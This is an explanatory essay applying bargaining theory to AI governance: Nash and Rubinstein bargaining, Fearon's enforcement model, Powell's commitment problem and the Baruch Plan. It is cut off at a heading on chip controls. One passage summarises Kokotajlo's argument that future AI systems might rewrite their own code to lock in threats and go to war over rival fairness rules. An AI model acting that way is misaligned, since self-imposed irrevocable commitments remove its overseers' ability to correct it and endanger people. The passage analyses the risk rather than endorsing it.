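# The Timing of AI Governance Commitments and the Leverage of Acting Early

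## What early commitment and leverage mean

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, institutions and promises through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is made up of commitments, meaning acts that give a state or a firm something to lose if it later changes course. A government can still break a treaty it has signed, and a company can still abandon a public pledge, but each then faces retaliation, legal action or damage to its reputation.

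Governments and companies can commit early, before frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) has the abilities that worry them, or they can wait until they know more about those abilities. Waiting may give them better-informed rules, but it also changes what each party can get from the others in return for agreeing. That effect is easy to misjudge because the same delay can strengthen one party, weaken another, and make a deal either more valuable to both or not worth having.

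### Kinds of commitment

The most formal kind of commitment is a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights agreement that had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A statute binds everyone within one legislature's jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act, for example, binds firms that sell AI systems in the EU. A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise about its own conduct, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the AI developer will manage catastrophic risks.

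A conditional commitment takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Anthropic's policy contains such a commitment, which applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a model above a defined level of capability and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has catastrophic risk under control. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

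These labels are a poor guide to how tightly a commitment binds. The convention, which sounds like the strongest of them, is itself conditional on others joining, since five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify it before it enters into force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed the EU as the only party to have ratified by October 2026, two years after the first signatures. The EU has also declared that it will apply the convention's duties to private firms through its AI Act, so that statute binds a company selling in Europe whatever happens to the convention.

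Company pledges are among the least binding commitments. Anthropic's board can change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this type of policy in 2023, never thought it had to be unbreakable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls the hope that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard, which is a real penalty but a much smaller one than a fine.

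What a party would lose by backing down matters for bargaining as well as for compliance. Negotiators sometimes commit themselves publicly to a position before talks begin, as when a government rouses its voters against concessions. The economist Abhinay Muthoo explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) that this tactic helps only if the negotiator would lose enough by backing down. Otherwise the other side waits for them to do so.

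### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem exists when several agreements would each leave all the parties better off than no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. In Muthoo's example, the owner of a house will sell for anything above £50,000 and a buyer will pay up to £70,000. Both gain from any price in between, but each extra pound in the price benefits the owner at the buyer's expense.

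In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argues that virtually all international cooperation has to begin with bargaining over terms. A treaty on arms, trade or pollution can almost always be written in many ways, and governments will disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore treats the choice of terms as a separate stage, before any question of cheating arises. The same is true of AI. Two governments might both prefer inspected data centres to an unrestrained race, but still disagree about how large a training run should need a permit, who does the inspecting, and whether a country may keep the chips it already has.

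The standard answer to where in the range the parties will settle comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) starts from each party's breakdown payoff, which is what it would have if the two did not cooperate, and then sets some conditions for a reasonable outcome. The parties should not settle on one deal when another would be better for both. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list of options, they should still choose it from a shorter list that includes it. Nash proved that the only deal that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their breakdown payoffs. Where they can divide the value freely, as with money, this means splitting the gain equally.

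Suppose that a deal is worth 10 in total to two countries, A and B. If talks fail, A gets 3 and B gets 1. Agreeing therefore creates a gain of 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, and each country receives half of it on top of its breakdown payoff:

- A gets 3 + 3 = 6.
- B gets 1 + 3 = 4.

The product of the gains is 3 × 3 = 9. Dividing the whole evenly, 5 each, would give gains of 2 and 4, with a product of 8.

A and B are equally skilled negotiators and share the gain equally in this example, so A does better only because it needs the deal less. Leverage is the ability to obtain better terms from others because one needs the deal less or can change what they get without it. Here, A's share equals half of (10 + A's breakdown payoff − B's breakdown payoff). A therefore gains half a point by raising its own breakdown payoff by one or by lowering B's by one. Fearon uses the word "power" in much the same way, to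 describe the position of the state that loses less when there is no cooperation.

Economists often call the breakdown payoff an outside option, but Muthoo reserves that term for an alternative that a party can take only by leaving the talks for good. Such an alternative often has no effect. If A could collect its 3 only by leaving, B could ignore the threat, since A would hardly give up an equal share of 5 to take 3. The alternative would matter only if it were worth more than 5, and B would then only need to match it. Nash's subtraction suits talks in which the parties receive their fallback payoffs while they negotiate, or which outside events may end at any time. AI negotiations look more like this, because countries and companies go on building AI while their representatives talk.

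These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how to assign a number such as 3 to a country's prospects without an AI treaty, and Nash assumed rational bargainers who know each other's preferences completely. The example is useful because it has few variables, and each of them can change over time.

### What time can change

The breakdown payoffs are the most obvious of these parts. Suppose A pulls ahead in AI and its fallback rises from 3 to 5. The gain from agreeing shrinks to 4, and A now gets 7 while B gets 3. The deal is still worth 10 and B has bargained no worse, but B gets less because it negotiated later. Any US-China talks on AI face this problem, since each government has to guess whether it will be relatively stronger or weaker in a year.

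Delay can also change how much there is to gain. Fearon lists events that "open up" deals where none existed before, such as the scientific knowledge that preceded the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, or a party that wants freer trade taking office. If a similar event raises the value of the deal from 10 to 14 and the fallbacks stay the same, A gets 8 and B gets 6, so both gain from waiting. The value can also fall, as in Muthoo's example of two firms bargaining over the returns from a new technology until an outsider invents a better one and leaves them with nothing to divide. A pact between two leading AI developers could similarly become pointless if a third developer outside the pact caught up.

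In real talks, each side knows its own fallback better than the other side does and has a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose A claims it would get 7 without a deal, and B claims it would get 4. The claims add up to 11, which is more than the deal is worth, so if neither side backs down, the talks fail even though a deal would have produced a gain of 6. In both Fearon's and Muthoo's accounts, delay is partly a way of finding out who is bluffing, because a party that really can do without the deal loses less by holding out.

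However, more knowledge does not always make agreement easier. Suppose neither of the two countries knows yet which will have the fallback of 3 and which the fallback of 1. If both think the odds are even, each expects a fallback of 2, and they would split the deal 5 and 5. Once they know, the country with the fallback of 3 has grounds to ask for 6.

The last factor is enforcement, meaning whether a promise will hold. Suppose the numbers are yearly amounts in a ten-year deal, and a country that secretly cheats collects 10 a year until the other notices, after which both fall back to their breakdown payoffs. By cheating, A gains 4 for each year it goes unnoticed and loses 3 for each remaining year, so it comes out ahead if it can hide the cheating for more than about four years and three months. For B, which has the smaller share and so more to gain by cheating, the threshold is three years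 and four months. Fearon also finds, more generally, that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to renege.

This calculation can change over time in either direction. Better monitoring shortens the time a cheat can stay hidden. Fearon's example is the satellite, which made some arms treaties possible by making them checkable. But if technical progress doubles the gain from cheating, from 10 a year to 20, A needs less than two years undetected for cheating to be worthwhile. Governments that foresee this have little reason to negotiate seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how monitoring might work, sign something vague, or not talk at all. A vague early agreement on AI may therefore mean that its signatories doubt they could police a precise one, rather than that they do not care.

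### Windows

A window is a limited period in which a given agreement is acceptable to all the parties it needs. In the example, a window is open for at least one possible agreement as long as the two breakdown payoffs add up to less than 10, the parties recognise this, and they can rely on each other's promises.

The words "a given agreement" matter because some agreements stay acceptable for longer than others. Suppose A's fallback starts at 3 and grows by 1 every year while everything else stays the same. An even split of 5 and 5 is acceptable to A for two years, after which A would do better alone. The original split, with 6 for A and 4 for B, lasts for three years. Some agreement remains possible until the sixth year, when A's fallback reaches 9 and the gain from agreeing disappears. B's leverage falls by half a point a year from the start. So a party can be right that its position is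 getting worse while there is still plenty of time for a deal. It can also find that the deal it wanted is no longer possible, even though another one is.

Public discussion of AI usually describes the window for governing it as closing. Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) reported such a warning from United Nations experts. But some analysts expect the main window to open late. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, raises the possibility that rapid progress towards global rules will become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. In the example, a crisis lowers both fallbacks. If they fall from 3 and 1 to zero, the gain from agreeing rises from 6 to 10.

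These two views are compatible. The technical means of controlling AI could weaken each year while the political will to use them grows. The hard question would then be whether governments ever have enough of both at the same time.

### Three claims about acting early

People who call for speed in AI policy may mean that acting early helps whoever acts, that it helps everyone, or that acting late is impossible. They often do not say which, and each claim needs different evidence.

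The claim that acting early helps the one who acts is about how much each party gets. It is true if moving early gets the early mover a 7–3 split instead of 6–4, and it can be true even if nobody else benefits. Evidence for it would come from comparing the terms that early movers and latecomers obtained.

The claim that early action helps everyone is about the total value of a deal. It holds only if an early deal is worth more than a later one, or if acting early secures an agreement that the parties would otherwise miss. Committing early to gain leverage can even reduce that total. Suppose that A publicly binds itself to accept no less than 7, and B, for the same reason, binds itself to accept no less than 5. The demands add up to 12, but there are only 10 to divide, so the deal fails even though each commitment made sense for the country making it. Muthoo gives the same warning about governments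 that make incompatible promises to their voters.

The claim that late action is impossible is the boldest of the three and the most common in headlines. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (*Time*, 2026), Andrea Miotti argues for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the claim appears in the title's words "While We Still Can." The leaders of more than 20 countries who called for binding safety measures in September 2026 were more careful. According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), they warned that AI development could outpace the ability to control it, which makes late action risky but doesn't rule it out.

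To show that late action is impossible, one has to show that the gain from agreeing will vanish or that promises will become unenforceable, and also that nothing later will reverse this. A crisis of the kind Chatham House describes might reverse it. Even if the chance to agree will disappear for good, the deal on offer today may be a bad one. A country that would get a payoff of 3 without a treaty should refuse one that gives it 2, however little time is left.

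## Moving first and holding out

Nash's solution gives a split without describing the offers, refusals and delays that produce it. Rubinstein (1982) added those steps in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which makes it possible to separate what a party gains by going first from what it gains by being able to wait.

### Taking turns

Two parties, A and B, have something worth 1 to divide. A proposes a division. If B accepts, the talks end. If B refuses, a period passes and B makes a proposal, which A can accept or refuse, and so on with no limit on the number of rounds. The only penalty for refusing is delay. How much a party loses from delay depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the party values a gain one period later compared with the same gain now. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values 90 today as much as 100 next period.

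Call A's discount factor d1 and B's d2. Let x be the share A keeps when A makes the offer, and y the share B keeps when B makes it. On hearing A's offer, B knows that refusing would bring it y one period later, which is worth d2 × y now. A has to offer B that much and has no reason to offer more:

x = 1 − d2 × y

When it is B's turn to propose, the same reasoning gives:

y = 1 − d1 × x

Substituting for y gives x = 1 − d2 + d1 × d2 × x, and therefore:

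x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

This assumes that each party ignores any threat the other would not want to carry out when the time came. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof, which it credits to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, that no other split is then possible. The proof takes the worst share A could get when A opens and the best share B could get when B opens, and shows that the two equations above allow only one value for each.

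If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 52.6%, and B gets 47.4%. B could refuse and get 52.6% by opening the next round, but the wait would reduce the value of that share to 47.4%, the same as A's offer. A's advantage comes entirely from that wait, so it would nearly disappear if the parties could answer each other within minutes. As Binmore and colleagues show, two equally patient parties would then divide the gain equally, as in Nash's solution.

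Patience matters far more than who moves first. If A has a discount factor of 0.95 and B has one of 0.8, A gets 83% of the gain from agreement by moving first and 79% by moving second. In the earlier example, where an agreement creates a gain of 6 on top of fallbacks of 3 and 1, A would end up with 8 by moving first and 7.75 by moving second, instead of 6.

A government's patience in negotiations can depend on its assessment of risk as well as its temperament. If it sees a one-in-five chance each year that the talks will collapse or become pointless, it can value the gain from next year's agreement at no more than 0.8 of the gain from this year's. In AI negotiations, the party most convinced that time is running out should therefore expect the worst terms, at least if the other side knows how worried it is.

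The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. Rubinstein also considered parties that lose a fixed amount in every period without a deal, instead of a fraction of its value. If A loses even slightly less per period than B, A gets everything when it makes the first offer. If A loses slightly more, it gets only the amount B loses in one period. Rubinstein also assumed that the parties do nothing to each other while they disagree. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties' actions between offers affect their payoffs, and found that the talks could then have several outcomes instead of one. Their model fits countries that keep building data centres while they negotiate.

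### Irreversible first moves

A's opening offer in Rubinstein's model does not bind A, who can ask for something else in the next round. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by irreversibly giving up the freedom to concede, because the other side then has to choose between accepting and letting the talks fail. If A in the example could bind itself to take no less than 8, B would do better to accept 2 than to fall back on 1.

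The hard part is making a true commitment, since the tactic fails if backing down is easy. Schelling doubted that negotiators can often bind themselves this firmly, and Binmore and colleagues share his doubt. Small details of procedure can decide whether the other side believes a final offer. In face-to-face talks, a party that wants to leave usually has to hear one more offer first, which gives its opponent a last chance to save the deal. When traders make binding deals over the telephone, one of them can make an offer and threaten to hang up, but Binmore and colleagues report that this threat may or may not be believable.

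A first move can also be something a party builds or sells. The standard example comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units on sale. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If A can irrevocably put 6 units on the market first, B's best reply is to sell only 3. The price falls to 3, so A earns 18, which is 2 more than before, and B earns 9, which is 7 less.

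The move only works if A can't reverse it. Once B has settled on 3 units, A could earn more, 20.25, by cutting its own sales to 4.5. If B expects A to do that, B has no reason to hold back. This is why building a factory deters a rival more than announcing one, and the same should be true of data centres.

Moving first is less harmful to the other side when both sides mainly want their choices to match. Suppose countries A and B have different tests for dangerous AI capabilities, and companies would benefit if both used the same one. Each country gets 3 if both adopt its own test, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if the tests differ. Once A has written its test into law, B does best to copy it. A gets 3, and B gets 2 that it might have lost in a long dispute. The move fails if B has a large enough market to keep its own test and wait for A to repeal the law.

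### When committing first backfires

Now suppose that A, moving first, commits to restraint by binding itself to sell 3 units instead of 4. B's best reply is to raise its own sales from 4 to 4.5, so total sales fall by only half a unit. A's earnings drop from 16 to 13.5, while B's rise to 20.25. Whether A gains from committing therefore depends on what it commits to, because B sells less when A expands and more when A cuts back.

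Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied what happens when a country cuts its pollution partly out of concern for other countries. The others respond by emitting more, so total emissions fall by less than the country's own cut and can even rise.

Bargaining can make matters worse, because a country that has already promised to cut has given away something it might have traded for concessions. Suppose that in the earlier example A binds itself to restraint before the talks begin, lowering its fallback from 3 to 2 and raising B's from 1 to 3. The gain from agreeing shrinks to 5. A then gets 4.5 instead of 6, and B, which has done nothing, gets 5.5 instead of 4.

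A's restraint might still encourage other countries to cut, by showing them that cutting is cheaper than they thought or by giving campaigners there an example to point to. The arithmetic above omits both effects. A can also make its restraint depend on what others do. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while no competitor is close behind. This condition protects the company from being overtaken, but it also means the promise does not apply in a close race.

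Committing first is riskier still if both parties try it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by consequences. Such an agent will give in to a believable threat if resisting would be worse, so whoever commits first can control what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, and before it has had time to think. In this argument, a party is first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, almost regardless of which committed earlier. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, they can lock in a disaster, like two drivers heading for each other who both throw out their steering wheels.

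The earlier example of incompatible demands, 7 for A and 5 for B out of a total of 10, shows when committing is worth the risk. If B has not bound itself, A gets 7 by committing and 6 by staying flexible. If B has bound itself, A gets 3 by committing, because the talks fail, and 5 by staying flexible. A should therefore commit only if it thinks the chance that B is doing the same is less than one in three. The same threshold applies to B. So a party should be most reluctant to bind itself when its opponent is likely to do the same, which is also when it will feel most pressure to hurry.

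Kokotajlo worries mainly about future AI systems, which might bind themselves by rewriting their own code. In one scenario, two systems each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than Nash's solution allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and go to war over the difference.

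Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems that foresee this problem may not avoid it, because each would benefit individually from committing sooner, even though all would benefit from learning more first. Kokotajlo also answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people, partly by arguing that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while software may not. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. It is probably smaller for governments, which can nearly always back down, although doing so hurts them politically.

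### Holding out for a better deal

In Rubinstein's basic model, the parties can refuse as often as they like, but the first offer is always accepted. Real negotiators wait, sometimes for decades. One reason is that they cannot divide everything as finely as Rubinstein assumed. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two parties can split a dollar only into whole cents, and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division could be the outcome. The choices in a treaty are much coarser than that, such as whether a government lets foreign inspectors into its data centres.

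Fearon's 1998 model is an extreme version of this, with two states and only two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. They begin with a war of attrition, in which each holds out, going without the benefits of an agreement, until one gives in. An enforcement phase follows, in which a state gains from cheating only until the other notices.

Political scientists had generally argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon agrees that this holds for enforcing agreements. In the ten-year deal described earlier, A gained from cheating only if it could hide the cheating for about four years and three months. In a twenty-year deal, A would have to hide it for about eight years and seven months, because it would lose more years of cooperation if caught.

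The extra length has the opposite effect on the talks. Suppose the only choices are a 6–4 split, which A prefers, and a 5–5 split, which B prefers. An even split would give A 2 a year more than its fallback, so each year of holding out costs A 2. Winning the better deal is worth 1 for every year it lasts. If the deal will run for ten years from the day of signing, A could hold out for up to five years and still come out ahead, provided B then gave in. If it will run for twenty, A could hold out for ten. B loses 3 for each year without a deal, so its limit is shorter, but that also doubles, from three years and four months to six years and eight months. (These sums ignore discounting.)

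In Fearon's model neither state knows exactly when the other will give in. When there is any delay at all, the average wait is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

Here x and y are A's shares, out of a total of 1, under the deal A prefers and the deal B prefers. The yearly costs of having no agreement are c1 for A and c2 for B. Both states discount the future at rate r, which is low when they are patient. In Fearon's example, the better deal gives a state everything and the worse deal gives it nothing, and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. If r is 10%, the average wait is 1 / (0.1 × 10), or one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63%. If r is 5%, the average wait is two years and the chance falls to 39%. These are the slow cases, because the model also has outcomes in which one side is likely to concede at once.

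Fearon's best historical evidence comes from the Cold War. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output" and that America should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was reasoning as if the Soviet Union would have to give in first. Difficulty in checking compliance also held back talks in the 1950s. Satellites could do much of the checking by the time the two countries negotiated the SALT I agreements, signed in 1972, but they still haggled, mainly over how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where, and over which missiles to count.

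The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reads the record of the 1950s differently. In his view, most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching, so there was no deal to hold out for. Fearon answers that Dulles and President Eisenhower did think the race costly and hoped for a better settlement of the wider Cold War later. Deciding between these readings is hard because a government that wants better terms and one that wants no agreement can behave the same way for years.

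Fearon's second set of cases comes from trade. Governments expect trade agreements to last and to be largely enforceable, and they bargain over them at length. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. By contrast, central banks that want to steady a currency together usually settle terms quickly, because the benefit will soon be gone. Territorial disputes, where a settlement might be permanent, can drag on, as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. These comparisons are rough, as Fearon says, because territory differs from currency policy in many ways besides how long an agreement lasts.

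If the mechanism is real, governments should find it easier to agree on a two-year limit on large AI training runs than on the charter of a permanent inspectorate, but the limit would be easier to cheat on. Holding out is also riskier in talks among many countries, because the others may make a deal without the holdout. France and Germany used this threat against Britain while the European Community was negotiating the Single European Act, its 1986 treaty on a common market. A small country could face the same pressure in AI talks, but the United States and China could not, because a global agreement without either of them would be worth little.

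### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long parties can hold out, but it often encourages them to hold out until it arrives. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which the parties settled 70% of cases in the 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker reported the same concentration of agreements near the deadline in laboratory bargaining. According to Gneezy and colleagues, this pattern is far more robust to changes in bargaining conditions than other findings about bargaining outcomes.

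Their own experiment tested whether a deadline also changes how much each side gets. A proposer and a responder had 25 tokens to divide, each worth five cents. The proposer made an offer, and if the responder rejected it, the proposer had to add at least one token or end the game with nothing for either. In theory the responder should get 24 tokens, because a proposer who cares only about money would always rather add another token than end the game. A deadline reverses this prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to ask for more.

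The 96 participants, mostly Boston students, each played 25 games with changing partners. The average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens without a deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute deadline and 10.52 with a one-minute deadline. This drop is far smaller than a swing from 24 to 1, so the participants cared about fairness or feared that others did. But the deadline moved the split towards the proposer, and the shorter deadline moved it further.

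Deadlines also led to more failed deals. Pairs failed to agree in 13% of games without a deadline, compared with about 20% with a three-minute deadline and 22% with a one-minute deadline, judging by the counts of agreements. Across all games, including those that ended without a deal, the one-minute deadline raised the proposer's average earnings from about 10.2 tokens to 11.3 and cut the responder's from about 11.7 to 8.2, so the proposer gained less than a third of what the responder lost.

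A credible deadline favours whoever can make the last offer, and weakens a party whose leverage came from being able to refuse again. For this to work, the other side also has to be aware of the deadline. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a responder who loses track of time and may reject even the final offer, not realising that it is final. This gives a proposer a reason to keep reminding everyone of the date.

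A deadline worked in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. The American negotiators' authority from Congress was due to expire in 1967, and the key concessions came only on the eve of that date. Fearon quotes John Evans, the historian of the talks, who thought other governments had been counting on America's need for a success. The US administration's failure to ask Congress for more time may have convinced them to stop waiting. In the Uruguay Round, Congress had provided for an extension in advance, and the negotiators let its deadlines pass. Deadlines the negotiators set themselves had hardly any effect.

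In the model in *Bargaining deadlines private information*, the parties reach more agreements when missing the deadline would leave them worse off, and they reach a larger share of those agreements at the last moment. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, find that an extension hurts the parties if they have stopped making concessions only until the deadline, but helps if they have stopped for good.

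All this assumes that everyone knows the deadline. *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines* traces last-minute agreements to each side's optimism about its own bargaining power, and shows that the last-minute rush disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers very frequently. Nobody knows when AI will become too capable for an agreement to work, so negotiators have no last minute to wait for. An AI summit has a date, but the governments that set it can change it.

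## Bargaining while power shifts

In the examples so far, a party that was losing ground had to accept worse terms, but the two sides could still make a deal as long as their fallbacks added up to less than the total at stake. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that a deal can fail even when the fallbacks add up to much less. When one side is about to become much stronger, the other has little reason to trust its promises and may prefer to use its own strength before the balance shifts.

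### Why a rising power cannot always buy peace

Wars, coups and sanctions all destroy something of value, so some division of what is at stake would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. The standard explanation for why they fight anyway is that one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on misjudgement, and some wars seem to require such an explanation. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

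Suppose two countries share a benefit worth 1 a year, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. Neither country can commit to how the benefit will be divided in the future. Either can go to war to take the whole stream, but war destroys part of it, and the odds of winning change from year to year. D is the declining country, whose odds are getting worse, and R is the rising one.

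To keep D from fighting now, R has to offer at least what D could get by fighting. R can hand over all of this year's benefit, which is 1. From next year on, R can promise only what it could not take by force, because D knows that R would break any more generous promise. So D fights if:

D's fighting payoff now > 1 + 0.9 × (10 − R's fighting payoff next year)

Since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, this is the same as:

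D's fighting payoff now + 0.9 × R's fighting payoff next year > 10

Suppose fighting reduces each country's payoff by 1 and the winner takes everything, worth 10. D has a 0.7 chance of winning today, so its payoff from fighting is 7 − 1 = 6. If that chance will fall to 0.3 next year, R's payoff from fighting then will also be 7 − 1 = 6. The sum is 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, which exceeds 10, so no deal holds. R can credibly offer at most this year's benefit of 1 plus 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, and D can get 6 by fighting now. If D's chance will fall only to 0.6, R's payoff from fighting next year will be 4 − 1 = 3, and the sum is 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7. R can then offer up to 7.3, which is more than D would get by fighting. A deal is possible as long as D's chance next year is at least about 0.46.

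The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If D's chance falls evenly from 0.7 to 0.3 over four years, R can give D the entire benefit for those four years, worth 3.44 today, and 4 out of 10 after that, worth 2.62 today. The total, 6.06, is slightly more than D expects from fighting. If the fall takes three years, the same approach gives D only 5.63, so D fights.

Deals are easier to keep when war would bring heavier losses. If each country's losses from war are 2, the sudden fall from 0.7 to 0.3 gives 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and a deal can survive it. Two nuclear powers, whose losses would be far greater, should therefore be able to keep a deal through very large shifts. But the same reasoning applies to any way of securing an advantage that involves some loss, and most involve smaller losses than war. If each side's losses are only 0.2, even the mild fall from 0.7 to 0.6 gives 6.8 +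 0.9 × 3.8 = 10.22, and the deal fails.

Powell finds this pattern in several studies unrelated to war between states. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, the rich seize power during an economic crisis because the poor cannot promise to keep taxes low after the crisis. Rui de Figueiredo argues that a political party that expects to be out of office most of the time has reason, when it does win, to protect its policies with procedures that make them hard to change, although this also makes them less flexible. He found support for this in the dates when American states adopted rules such as the line-item veto. A government that expects to lose the next election has the same reason to entrench its AI rules early, even if they are clumsy.

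### Shifts that a state chooses

R in this example simply grows stronger, as a country might through faster economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If D can see R's weapons programme and would go to war to stop it, R can expect only its payoff from fighting today, 3 − 1 = 2. R does better not to start the programme, so the threat of war prevents the shift without a war. D would not go to war over a smaller programme that would reduce D's chance only to 0.6, so R can go ahead with it.

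Secrecy changes the result, because R may hope to finish the programme before D finds out, and D, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme, but the United States could not be sure of that beforehand. On this account, the danger comes more from the difficulty of detecting the shift than from the shift itself. This matters for AI because a better training method is harder to detect than a large data centre, which is easy to see from above.

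Concessions can also shift power if the parties are bargaining over something that makes its owner stronger. Powell's examples are the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel, and Czechoslovakia in 1938. Fearon showed that if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the weaker side gives way a little at a time and nobody fights, even though each concession invites a further demand. War follows when a single concession makes the odds jump, and in Powell's version the jump has to be large. If fighting destroys a fifth of the whole, as in the first example above, war is certain only if the jump is at least 25 percentage points. Advanced chips also make their owner stronger, but governments can license them in small batches, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

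### The Baruch Plan

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and knew the monopoly would not last. People who argue for an early deal on AI most often cite the US attempt to trade that monopoly for international control.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a panel of consultants to help prepare his country's position. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. In a report that the government published in March, the panel argued that inspectors alone could never police rival national programmes. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of production. The authority would spread its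 plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alarm everyone else without gaining a decisive head start.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that violators must face certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Acheson disliked the veto clause and expected it to ensure that the Soviets would refuse.

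Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then deal with control. The Soviet Union objected that Baruch's stages would leave the American monopoly in place while other countries opened their mines and factories to outsiders. It also objected to losing its veto and to an authority with a Western majority managing part of the Soviet economy.

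Both orders had the flaw Powell describes, because each government was asking the other to weaken itself first. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy and its own programme and then depend on an American promise to disarm, while Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs and then depend on a Soviet promise to admit inspectors. The commission approved the American approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto later blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

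Any chance of the agreement Baruch wanted, in which no country had bombs of its own, probably ended that day, but it is doubtful that such a chance ever existed. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The US Navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) review the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and find that radical schemes for control won broad support, but that this support was often tenuous and sometimes cynical. A proposal's popularity, or a large vote for it, does not show that the American and Soviet governments would have accepted the same terms.

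An earlier approach might have gone better. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, when neither side would have known exactly what it was giving up. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised Truman to approach Moscow directly and warned against negotiating while "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip." Neither president was persuaded. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubts that greater openness would have changed Stalin's mind about wanting a bomb, but nobody can test this.

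The monopoly also gave the United States less leverage than its leaders expected. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating, and came back with nothing. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. A preventive war would have been very destructive, which helps explain why the United States let its rival catch up. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. A government that overestimates its lead will hold out for better terms than it can get.

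### The American lead and the chip controls

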